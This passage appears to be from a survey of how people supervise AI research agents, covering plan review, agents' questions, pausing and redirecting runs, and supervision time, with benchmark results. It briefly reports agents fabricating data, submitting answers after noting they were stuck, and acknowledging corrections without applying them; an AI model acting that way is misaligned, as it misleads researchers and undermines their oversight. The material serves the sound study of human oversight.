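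A plan becomes outdated when the agent learns something that undermines the reasons for approving it. A dataset may lack a variable, a calculation may take three times as long as expected, or a measure may turn out to be faulty, as the jet distance did. Sticking to the plan then wastes work, but changing it without telling anyone makes the earlier approval meaningless.

A practical rule is for the agent to return the plan for approval when a change affects the plan's assumptions, comparisons, budget, stopping rule or the meaning of its outcomes, and to log other changes for later inspection. Requiring approval for every change would bring back the problems of frequent permission prompts. In the physics project, for example, the installed software couldn't read part of a settings file, so the agent translated the syntax and ran the same events again to check that the simulated detector responded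 as before. A repair like this can simply be logged because it doesn't change the scientific plan.

Using synthetic data instead of real observations, as the agent in the sea-temperature project did at first, changes an assumption, so the plan should return for review even if its steps stay the same. In the invented training experiment, runs that took 60 minutes each would raise the total from 10 hours to 15. The agent shouldn't quietly train fewer models to save time, because that would weaken the comparison.

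When a revised plan comes back for review, the reviewer needs to see what changed and why. Cocoa replanned automatically 14 times in the lab study, and some participants wanted to keep the old steps for reference. In the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, changing an early assumption regenerated everything after it and discarded people's later edits. One participant worried about having to reread everything after each small change. Another suggested that the system highlight only the parts that were no longer valid, which would show a reviewer where to look.

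Designers can anticipate some of these changes by scheduling a second review after a small trial. The reviewer then has evidence about running times and faulty measures, and little work is lost if the plan has to change. The final test should not use the trial data, because a plan adjusted to fit those data will tend to look good on them.

If the agent proposes changing the plan after seeing the main results, a person's approval is not a sufficient check, because that person may also want a positive result. The agent can still run the new analysis, but the write-up should label it exploratory and report the original plan's result beside it.

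## Can the agent decide when to ask?

Agents can only partly judge when to ask. They can ask useful questions about gaps they notice, but in tests they overlook many gaps and often act on mistaken beliefs without asking. Escalation can therefore add to the gates in a run but not replace them.

An agent that decides when to ask pauses where it is uncertain, so nobody has to watch the run. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and ten are wrong. If it asks about six of the wrong decisions and nine of the right ones, a person answers 15 questions, and 40% of them concern an error. Fifteen pauses at random moments would catch only one or two errors on average, so each of the agent's questions is about four times as likely to concern an error as a random check.

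But the person never hears about the other four errors, and these are probably the ones the agent was most confident about. An agent that recognised only one of its ten errors might ask equally sensible questions, so the person can't tell from the questions how many errors the agent has missed.

### Ninety-two questions and no answers

Emami and colleagues tested how readily an agent based on GPT-5-mini asks for help with research. They gave it ten tasks from AstaBench, a set of tests for scientific agents. Each task runs from an idea to a finished report.

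| Condition | Questions asked in ten tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No means of asking | 0 | 0.39 |
| A tool for asking, with encouragement to use it | 1 | 0.36 |
| An instruction to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

When it was only encouraged to ask, the agent tended to make an assumption and carry on if a critical resource was missing. Emami and colleagues also saw fabricated data or results in this experiment, which is a good reason to want agents to ask.

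Every question received an automatic message to continue, so the fall from 0.39 to 0.24 doesn't measure the value of human answers. The last condition is closer to a test of an agent that keeps asking questions when its user is away. The constant questions may have distracted the model or used up its steps, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is small enough to be due to chance.

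Forcing the agent to ask also produced mostly requests for the user to assess its work. These made up about 71% of the 92 questions, while 25% asked for guidance, such as a preference between options, and only 4% asked for a correction. A researcher answering these questions would mostly be approving work, with the same risk of approval fatigue as with permission prompts.

### Do agents notice what is missing?

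*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice gaps that often become visible only after work has begun. The researchers removed or obscured necessary information, usually three to five pieces, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task required a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a missing fact only if the question was about that fact.

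| Task and model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions about a real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
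| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

Success here means that at least one of three attempts passed. The collapse in success exaggerates how poor the agents' judgment was, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time. The share of gaps found is a better measure of what agents notice. Even in the best result, the agent missed about 40% of gaps, and on programming tasks every model missed more than 60%.

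The models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, and giving them someone to ask hardly changed this. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised its difficulties more often but didn't always act on them. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Similarly, the files of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied contained serious criticisms that didn't change the direction of the work. A separate program could search an agent's notes for such admissions and pause the run when it finds one, so that the agent wouldn't have to decide when to ask.

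An agent can't ask everything at the start, because some questions arise only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in a database task when it had only the description, and 61% when it could also explore the data.

Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap in the task and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, then added a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. But this method needs a list of the gaps in every training task, which a research project doesn't have. The most damaging gap may also be one that nobody has thought of.

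These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may ask more readily. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether models promise things they can't deliver, such as a reminder or a later callback. In one condition, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its responses, compared with 45.9% for a group of open-weight models. When GPT-6.1 Sol had a scheduling tool, it often asked a question before acting. However, it graded its own replies. The tasks also weren't research, and a missing time in a reminder request is much easier to notice than an unexamined assumption in an experiment.

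### When does an answer come too late?

A good question is less useful once the agent has built on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing information from tasks and supplying it at fixed points in the run. The agents couldn't ask, so the results separate the effect of timing from the agents' ability to notice the missing information.

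The table shows success rates for two kinds of missing information. "Goal" means the task didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means it didn't specify the source of the data. The percentage columns show how far through the run's expected length the answer arrived.

| Task and missing information | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
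| Tool use, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run, while information about inputs remains useful until about halfway. The tool-use results support the conclusion about goals but give less support to the one about inputs, since an answer about inputs at 30% or 50% of the run raised success by only three percentage points. In code repair, an answer about the goal still helped a great deal at 90%, but some of those repairs needed only one action, so an answer at 90% wasn't always late. Each row of the table covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the table supports asking early more strongly than it supports any particular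 deadline.

In a second experiment, three models could decide whether to ask questions during 300 sessions of simulated office work with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%. Every task lacked information, so asking in half of them isn't obviously excessive, though Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%. Even agents with full information usually failed these tasks, so it is difficult to judge how much the questions helped.

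For a research agent, the results favour settling the purpose of the study before work begins. A plan review can do this without relying on the agent to notice that the purpose is unclear. The agent often can't ask questions about data until it has opened the files, but it should ask them then, before it fits a model.

### How much can a few questions improve?

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, report a large gain from occasionally asking the user questions. Their Microsoft research system, also called Magentic-UI, has agents that browse the web, write code and work with files. It asks about an unclear request before planning. During the work, it asks the user for clarification or help only after its other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this rule through informal use because they had no record of when it was right to interrupt.

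Working alone, Magentic-UI correctly answered 30.3% of 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. When a language model played the user and had extra information about each task, the system answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. When the simulated user had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, the system answered 42.6% correctly and asked for help in 4.3% of tasks.

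The agent's questions can't explain the whole gain. Help during a run can only change the outcome of tasks in which the agent asked for it, so it accounts for at most 10 of the 21.6 percentage points gained with the informed user, and at most 4.3 of 12.3 points with the stronger model. The simulated user also gave feedback on every plan and supplied a final answer when the system had none, which happened in 18% of tasks with the informed user. The informed user also had a human-written solution plan and revealed the answer in up to 6% of tasks, despite instructions not to. The experiment supports combining plan review, help on request and a fallback for failed runs, but it doesn't show that help on request alone would achieve the same gain.

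Running time may help detect trouble without asking the agent how confident it is. On a set of web tasks, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and unsuccessful ones 237 seconds. Running time is a crude signal, since some tasks are long, but a program can measure it reliably. A research system could pause when a step takes several times as long as planned, or when an experiment gives identical results under conditions that should differ. AutoResearchClaw already prints a warning in the second case and then adjusts the difficulty of the experiment. It could also send the warning to a person.

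### Written reasons to pause

Designers can also specify when an agent must ask. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Deep Research that works in short cycles of literature search and data analysis. After each cycle, a separate agent decides whether to continue or pause for the researcher.

The agent pauses if the research question is ambiguous, if the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions, if findings contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis, or if the same evidence supports competing conclusions. It also pauses before a substantial analysis that the researcher didn't request. Even when the work seems to be going well, it pauses if the hypothesis is stable and well supported or if more work would add little.

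Pausing at apparent success is a good idea because a confident error can look exactly like a success. The false claim about formate in the catalyst study involved no contradiction that would have made an agent stop. A pause when the hypothesis seemed settled would at least have let a person see the claim and ask whether the two calculations were comparable.

Written reasons are easier to check than a general instruction to ask when uncertain. If two findings conflicted and the system continued, a researcher can find this in the log and correct the rule. But the agent still has to judge whether a conflict exists or a question is ambiguous, and it can get this wrong. Deep Research also limits the number of cycles, to five by default in this mode, so a run can't continue indefinitely even if the agent sees no reason to stop.

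It is unknown whether these pauses come at the right moments. Weidener and colleagues tested only the part of the system that analyses data, and no people took part in the tests.

### What does a system learn from approvals?

SmartPause, a feature of AutoResearchClaw, uses an estimate of the system's uncertainty at each stage rather than written reasons, and pauses if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues explain that the threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrides it and continues without them at stages they nearly always approve.

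This makes sense if approval means the work was good, but people also approve flawed work, especially when they are tired. The following argument is an inference from the description of SmartPause, not a result that Liu and colleagues report. None of their seven schedules tests the feature separately.

Suppose that one stage has a serious flaw in 2% of runs and an attentive reviewer catches 90% of these flaws. Another stage has a flaw in 13% of runs, but its reviewer is tired and catches only 14%, about the same share as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. If neither reviewer rejects good work, both override the system in about 1.8% of runs. The system would therefore learn to pause rarely at both stages, even though flawed work gets past the reviewer in about one run in 500 at the first stage and one in nine at the second.

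Removing the second pause does little immediate harm, since the reviewer was catching almost nothing. But the system now treats the stage as safe, which is dangerous because without the pause the researcher has few chances to override it, and the system gets little evidence that it was wrong. The same problem arises if a stage is reliable at first but becomes unreliable when the project moves to a new dataset.

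Occasional checks on stages that normally pass would guard against this. If the system paused for a random one in 20 of the checks it would otherwise skip, and the reviewer caught 70% of flaws, catching a flaw at the unreliable stage would take about 220 runs on average, which is too slow for most laboratories. A rested person could instead review 20 saved outputs from past runs in one sitting. They would have an 85% chance of finding at least one flaw at the unreliable stage, compared with 25% at the reliable one.

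A system could also give less weight to approvals that took only a few seconds, or occasionally insert known errors to measure how often the reviewer catches them. Decisions with serious consequences should have gates that the learning rule can't remove, however often reviewers have approved such decisions.

### What should a good question contain?

A question from an agent often reaches someone who has been thinking about something else. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, and some struggled to work out what the agent had done when they returned to a task. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to receive several questions at once. Four wanted a third option when the system offered only approval or rejection.

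A good question therefore states the decision, the options, the relevant evidence, what the agent would do by default and what will happen if nobody answers. The invented experiment on near-duplicate documents needed 15 training runs of 40 minutes each, or 10 hours in total, but the computer was free for only eight hours a night. The agent could ask about it as follows.

| Part of the question | Example |
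|---|---|
| Decision | Should the experiment take one night or two? |
| Options | Train four models per comparison tonight and stop; train the fifth model for each comparison tomorrow night; or suggest something else |
| Evidence | Two trial runs took 39 and 41 minutes, so 12 of the 15 runs fit into tonight |
| Default | Use two nights, because the approved plan has five models per comparison |
| If nobody answers | Start the 12 runs that both options need, then do the other three tomorrow at 8 p.m. |

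The researcher can answer this question without opening the log, and the agent loses no time while it waits. A question like "The experiment exceeds the available time. How should I proceed?" would leave the researcher to work out the options.

No experiment has tested whether questions in this form lead to better decisions. Stating a default is also risky because people may simply adopt it, as the analysts in the farm study mostly did. This hardly matters for a scheduling question, but when the researcher has to choose between two interpretations of a result, the agent could show the evidence and options first and give its own preference only after the researcher has answered.

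An agent should also look for the answer itself before it asks, but not for too long. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse this choice mathematically. Let p be the probability that the answer is somewhere in the available records, and α the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

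If p and α are both 0.5, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 6% after three. At some point another search takes more time than it is likely to save, and the agent should ask.

In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent that has asked a question can continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work to do may therefore do better by asking sooner, since it can work while it waits. If a researcher checks messages every two hours, an agent with two hours of independent work left should send its question right away instead of waiting until that work runs out.

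When several agents share one person, the best order for answering their questions depends on all the questions waiting. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method for scheduling these questions reduced the total cost by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. But the method assumes that every answer is correct and that each agent knows what information it lacks, so it can't produce a question about an error that the agent hasn't noticed.

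An agent should treat silence as permission only if its default is easy to reverse. For example, training three more models the next night uses some electricity, but the researcher can ignore the results. If the default is hard to reverse, the agent should hold that step and do other work. When the agent proceeds on its default, it should record the unanswered question beside the result, so the researcher can still disagree with the choice before relying on the result.

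## How can a person redirect a run without losing work?

A person can redirect a run without losing much work if the system saved its state before the mistake and recorded which later results depend on the mistake. Otherwise they have to start again or carry on with results that may be wrong. Agents can't yet reliably identify which results a correction invalidates, and they often accept the correction but keep using those results.

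### What do experienced users do?

People who use agents a lot seem to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

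Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. New users check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and users may lose little by giving up approvals, since testers in the company's later experiment missed most of the dangerous commands.

But other explanations also fit. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approvals. Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. The rates are also per turn, so if experienced users' turns are longer, they may not interrupt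 more often per hour. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

Many interruptions also weren't meant to correct the agent. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% they changed the requirements. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they redirect the agent in about 3% of turns, or somewhat more because the list of reasons is incomplete.

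The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Most of these users could therefore watch the agent work. Someone who leaves a research run going overnight will notice a problem later, when there is more work to lose.

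### Editing the plan while the agent works

In ResearStudio, the live plan is a text file called TODO.md. A planner model writes the steps, and an executor model carries them out with tools for searching, reading documents and running code. The user's screen shows each tool call and file change as it happens, and every script before it runs.

A user who notices a faulty line in a script can press pause, and the system holds all further calls to the language models. The user can then correct the script, rewrite the plan or run a command. The system saves the change in the shared workspace and notifies the executor, which continues from the edited files when the user presses resume. The user can also return to an earlier version of a file or start a branch to try an alternative.

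ResearStudio answered about 70% of the questions in the GAIA benchmark correctly, but Yang and Weng ran that test without any human intervention. The score shows that a system with these controls can perform well when nobody uses them. Yang and Weng acknowledge that they haven't measured whether using the controls improves the results, and that continuous monitoring can be mentally demanding.

A user who only checks in occasionally needs an overview as well as a detailed log. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research problems with a measurable score, in which several agents try different approaches at once. A web page shows how the scores have changed, how much of the budget the run has used and what each agent has done. In a separate terminal window, the user can open any agent's session and type a message to that agent. Xin and colleagues didn't measure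 the effect of such messages.

### What makes a pause safe?

An agent should normally stop between actions. In the catalyst study, a process died while writing a calculation's history to disk, which left the file incomplete. The calculation then failed each time it read the file, and the scheduler kept restarting it. The processor looked busy throughout, so a basic check would have missed the problem. The eventual fix was to discard the damaged history and keep the intact record of the electron density. Fei and colleagues credit their system, MatHarness, with tracing the fault, but they also list the fix among the human interventions.

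The saved state has to contain enough for the agent to continue. MatHarness keeps the goals, plans, results, failures and scientific claims in a permanent record, and links each claim to the files that support it. It stores the agent's current interpretation separately and periodically rebuilds it from the record. Rebuilding is useful after a correction, because an agent that only carries its earlier reasoning forward may keep relying on a conclusion after losing the evidence for it.

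EurekAgent keeps a version history of its files, in which the agents describe each solution and what they changed. After an interruption, the run resumes from the latest files with the time left in its budget. Going back to an earlier version restores only the files, so the agent may still have the discarded results in its conversation history.

A pause also needs a rule for jobs that are already running. Holding calls to the language model doesn't by itself stop a job on a computing cluster, and the job may continue for hours. The system could let the job finish, tell it to save its progress and stop, or cancel it. The best choice depends on the job, so the designer should set a default for each type. The system must also stop the right job. In the catalyst study, people restricted which processes the agent could end and didn't allow it to end any on shared processors.

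Finally, the system should record who changed what. ResearStudio lets the user and the agent edit the same files, which makes it easy to correct a single line. In MatHarness, people send guidance messages or decide on an agent's proposals instead of editing files directly. The system logs each intervention, so a reader can later trace a conclusion to the agent's reasoning or to a human decision. A version history could allow direct edits and keep them traceable if it recorded the author of each change and the reason for it.

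### What did people change in the catalyst study?

Fei and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of human intervention, five of which occurred in the study.

| Kind of intervention | Number | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Setting the research objective |
| Domain clarification | 0 | |
| Local correction | 3 | Fixing the restart from a damaged file |
| Method constraint | 1 | Excluding results that suggested the surface had rearranged itself |
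| Goal steering | 2 | Splitting the study into two papers |
| Approval or escalation | 9 | Moving computing time to the formate comparison |
| Termination | 0 | |

The method constraint shows how a correction can invalidate some results without affecting the others. The study measured how far each molecule shifted the energy that determines which metal collects at the surface. People set a limit of 0.5 electronvolts because a larger shift probably meant the surface had rearranged. Applying this limit removed eight of the 25 results and left the other 17 usable. The limit is rather crude, though, since the paper also relies on a later formate result that exceeds it, at −0.65 electronvolts.

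Changing the goal was less tidy. People split the study into two papers partway through, and the system later merged them back into one. But the finished manuscript still attributes some of its data to a "companion study" that was its own earlier draft. Fei and colleagues deliberately left the text unedited, and a reader would probably have caught this error. Similar leftover errors in data or code would be harder to spot.

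### A leak at hour three

The invented experiment on near-duplicate documents relied on an unchecked assumption that the training data contained none of the test questions. Suppose the researcher finds, three hours into the run, that many training documents quote test questions and their answers. The models may have memorised these answers, so their scores no longer measure how well they handle new questions.

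By then the agent has trained three of the 15 models, one on each version of the data, and is halfway through the fourth. The researcher traces the leak forward from the step where it entered the training data to find out what is still usable.

| Time | Work | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | Download the documents and test questions; write the code | Keep |
| 0:20–0:30 | Combine the documents into one collection | Redo without the documents that quote test questions |
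| 0:30–0:40 | List the near-duplicates and build three training sets | Remove the leaked documents from the list; rebuild the sets |
| 0:40–2:40 | Train and score three models | Mark the models and scores invalid; keep the running times |
| 2:40–3:00 | Train half of the fourth model | Stop |

The run restarts from the state saved at 0:20. The agent can reuse its list of near-duplicates, because whether two documents share 80% of their wording doesn't depend on the test. But it has to rebuild the training sets, because the number of documents removed at random must match the new number of duplicates.

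The saved state saves little more than 20 minutes of work in this case, because almost all of the work came after the error. If the mistake had been in the scoring code, the agent could have kept all three models and would only have had to score them again.

Keeping the old comparison would probably make removing duplicates look worse than it is, even though the leak affected all three models. Removing near-duplicates probably also removed repeated copies of the leaked answers, so the model trained without duplicates would have seen them less often.

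The researcher also needs to check the agent's notes and decisions. Suppose the agent had concluded from the first three scores that removing duplicates does harm, and had cancelled some of the remaining runs. The researcher would have to withdraw the conclusion and put the cancelled runs back in the plan. Links between claims and files, like those in MatHarness, make such decisions easier to find.

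If only a few test questions leaked, the researcher could keep all the training by deleting those questions from the test and scoring the finished models on the rest. The models might still have an advantage on closely related questions. The researcher should choose which questions to delete by searching for matching text, without looking at how each deletion changes the scores.

EurekAgent guards against a similar problem by keeping the evaluation program and any test data where agents can't read them. Agents submit solutions to a separate service, which returns a score. This would stop an agent from copying the test into its training data, but it wouldn't prevent the leak in this example, because the test questions were in the downloaded documents.

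### Stop at once or wait for a safe point?

The researcher who discovers the leak should stop the fourth training run immediately, because it would take another 20 minutes and produce an invalid result. If the researcher only wanted the scores broken down by topic, stopping would waste the 20 minutes already spent on training, so the message should wait until the run ends.

In less obvious cases, the choice depends on three quantities:

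- s is the working time that stopping now would lose.
- r is the time until the next safe point.
- q is the chance that the correction makes the current action useless.

Waiting wastes q × r on average, and stopping wastes (1 − q) × s. Stopping is therefore better when

q × r > (1 − q) × s.

A researcher who is 20 minutes into a 40-minute training run should stop it if the chance that something is wrong with it is above 50%. If the training program saved its progress five minutes ago, stopping loses only five minutes of work, and the threshold falls to 20%. Saving often therefore reduces the work lost when a researcher acts on a suspicion before confirming it.

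The rule ignores harm that the action does while it continues. If the agent is deleting data or sending messages to the wrong people, the person should stop it at once, even if this leaves a damaged file. A measurement that uses up part of a sample should usually finish, because stopping halfway uses up the same material and produces no result.

The system could also deliver a message immediately, without stopping anything, and let the agent fit it into its work. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on 200 tasks in which a main agent delegated work to subagents. The main agent received the subagents' results either one at a time while it was still working, or all together after every subagent had stopped. It succeeded in 26.0% of tasks with the earlier delivery and 29.7% with the later one. All nine models did worse with the earlier delivery, by 1 to 6 percentage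 points.

This is only weak evidence for holding a person's corrections, because the messages came from subagents and the system held them until all delegated work had ended, which may be much later than the next safe point. Part of the difference may have come from agents that stopped too soon. In one task, the main agent gave its final answer before a subagent had delivered a required plan, which couldn't happen when it had to wait for every result.

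### Do agents act on a correction?

Agents sometimes acknowledge a correction without applying it to work already under way. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models with new messages during 165 tasks on websites. The messages added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, and usually arrived about 60% of the way through the agent's original sequence of actions. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44%, and the other four models fewer. The study didn't test the agents with the complete request from the start, so it is unclear how many failures the interruptions caused.

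In one task, the user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then changed the starting point. In the failed attempt, the agent left the old starting point in the route planner and reported the times from there. A research agent could make the same mistake by agreeing that the training data had leaked and then including the old scores in its final chart.

The timing of the message had no consistent effect on the two strongest models. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message arrived a fifth of the way through and 57% when it arrived four-fifths of the way through, while the rate for Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues designed the messages to add information without invalidating earlier progress, so late corrections could still be harmful in research, where a leak can invalidate hours of work.

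Zeng and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and looked more closely at how they responded to late information. They scored the final outcome and whether the agent made the required changes, kept the work that was still valid, avoided harmful side effects and repeated the necessary checks. The models averaged between 19 and 45 out of 100. For three of the models, programs written with knowledge of the correct responses scored at least 96 on the same events. The scoring was somewhat harsh on the models, because an agent received zero if it ended the run before the information arrived.

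In one task, GPT-5.6 Terra received late requirements for the speed and memory use of a system described in a research proposal. It added them and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revised proposal. Telling agents to rebuild their whole plan after every message raised the scores of the three models tested by only about three points and increased the number of model calls by 7.5% to 10.2%. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the agents followed this instruction.

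Their criteria also make a useful checklist for writing a correction, although they didn't test this use. In the leak example, the researcher could tell the agent to rebuild the training sets without the leaked documents, keep the downloads and the code, and ignore the old scores in all later decisions. Before training resumes, a separate program should search the new sets for test questions and report how many it finds. That count is better evidence that the agent has applied the correction than a reply saying it has understood.

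## How much speed does control cost?

In the few projects that recorded it, people spent at most a quarter of a run's length supervising it. But a run can easily spend longer waiting for a person than being reviewed. With many runs at once, review becomes the slowest part of the work, and people may then review less rather than slow the agents down. Nobody has measured how much supervision slows research overall, because studies rarely separate time spent reviewing from time spent waiting.

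### Three kinds of time

Control affects the length of a project through three quantities:

- Active time is what the person spends reading, thinking and answering.
- Waiting time is how long the run stands still before the person attends to it.
- Saved time is the work the agent would have wasted if nobody had stopped it.

Suppose a run takes ten hours and has three 20-minute reviews. It may contain a flaw that would require six hours of repeated work unless a review catches it. The table shows how long the project takes if the reviewer always catches the flaw in time.

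| | No flaw | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Three reviews, each answered at once | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| Three reviews, each after an 80-minute wait | 15 hours | 15 hours |

The person spends one hour on the reviews in both cases. If they answer at once, reviewing shortens the project on average when the chance of a flaw is above 17%. If each request waits 80 minutes, the chance has to be above 83%. If the reviews catch 70% of flaws, prompt reviews still save time on average when the chance of a flaw is above 24%, but delayed ones never do.

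Researchers usually report only the total time a project took. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes a study of starlight in which people directed a group of specialised agents. The researchers estimate that the analysis, figures and first draft took less than a week, but they didn't report how much of that time was computation, waiting or active human effort.

Two projects from earlier sections reported active time. Ievlev and colleagues' mass spectrometer needed less than two hours of human attention in 8.1 hours, and Safdar and Saadeldin spent one to two hours a day watching their agent. Neither project had an unsupervised run for comparison. The physics project has no record of human time. AutoResearchClaw's three-gate schedule used scripted answers, so it can't show how long a run would wait for a real person.

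### What did studies of single projects measure?

*AISSISTANT* (Gaddipati, Keya and colleagues, 2025) reports a 65.7% time saving from a system that drafts review and perspective papers in data science under human oversight. Fifteen agents each handle one part, such as the research questions or the introduction, and the user chooses which outputs to pass on. Five experts took 34 minutes with the system and 99 minutes without it.

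This compares working with agents to working without them, so it doesn't measure how much the user's control slows the work. Measuring that would require running the same agents without the user's choices. Gaddipati and colleagues don't explain how they measured the times, or whether the 34 minutes include waiting for a model. Few people could write a publishable review in 99 minutes, so the manual task was presumably much smaller than a finished paper. The five users rated their control over the system at only 2.6 out of 5.

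*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested one system with and without supervision. In its "co-pilot" mode, the run stops after each subtask, and a person either lets it continue or sends the agent back with notes. External reviewers gave the co-pilot papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for the unsupervised ones. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.85. The evidence that supervision improved the papers is weak, because probably only four researchers took part, with two papers each, given that the co-pilot averages for each type of topic all fall on quarter points.

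Schmidgall and colleagues don't report how long people spent at these pauses, but the unsupervised system's running times show how much time each pause could save. With o1-mini, the model used for most of the co-pilot work, a run took 60 minutes. The literature review and the plan took about a minute each, preparing the data and running the experiments took 43 minutes, and interpreting and writing up the results took 15. Stopping the run after a bad plan could save up to 58 minutes, while stopping it after the experiments could save at most 15. If each of the seven pauses took ten minutes, including waiting, the run would take 130 minutes instead of 60.

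Conversation can also slow an agent down. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a person and an agent share a workspace, and either can edit the work or send a message at any time. For some tests, a language model played the user, and each task had a limit of 30 steps, which works like a deadline. The table shows the results for travel planning. The last column is calculated from the other two, with unfinished plans scored as zero.

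| Model and way of working | Finished in time | Score of finished plans (0 to 1) | Score with unfinished plans as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, alone | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, with user | 75% | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with user and extra decision step | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone | 99% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with user | 68% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with user and extra decision step | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 |

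When agents worked with the user, they finished fewer plans, but the plans they finished were better. For GPT-4o, the missed deadlines outweighed the better plans. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the better plans outweighed the missed deadlines only with an extra step in which the agent first chose whether to act, write to the user or do nothing. Many failures came from agents that ignored messages or repeated themselves, so better agents might lose less time.

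When 99 real people worked with the GPT-4o agent, they finished every task. They preferred the joint result to the agent's own in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analyses and 66% for surveys of related research. They were judging work they had helped to produce, and the agent working alone had only their original request. Shao and colleagues report the quality of the results and people's satisfaction, but not how much time people spent.

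One study compared free interaction with required turn-taking between the person and the agent. With 20 professionals for each of two tasks, 70% preferred free interaction, and some called it more efficient. The quality of the travel plans hardly differed (0.84 against 0.81). A person who can read and comment while the agent works adds less waiting time than one who has to answer before the agent continues.

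### When does a person make the result worse?

Time spent on a review is wasted if the review makes the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

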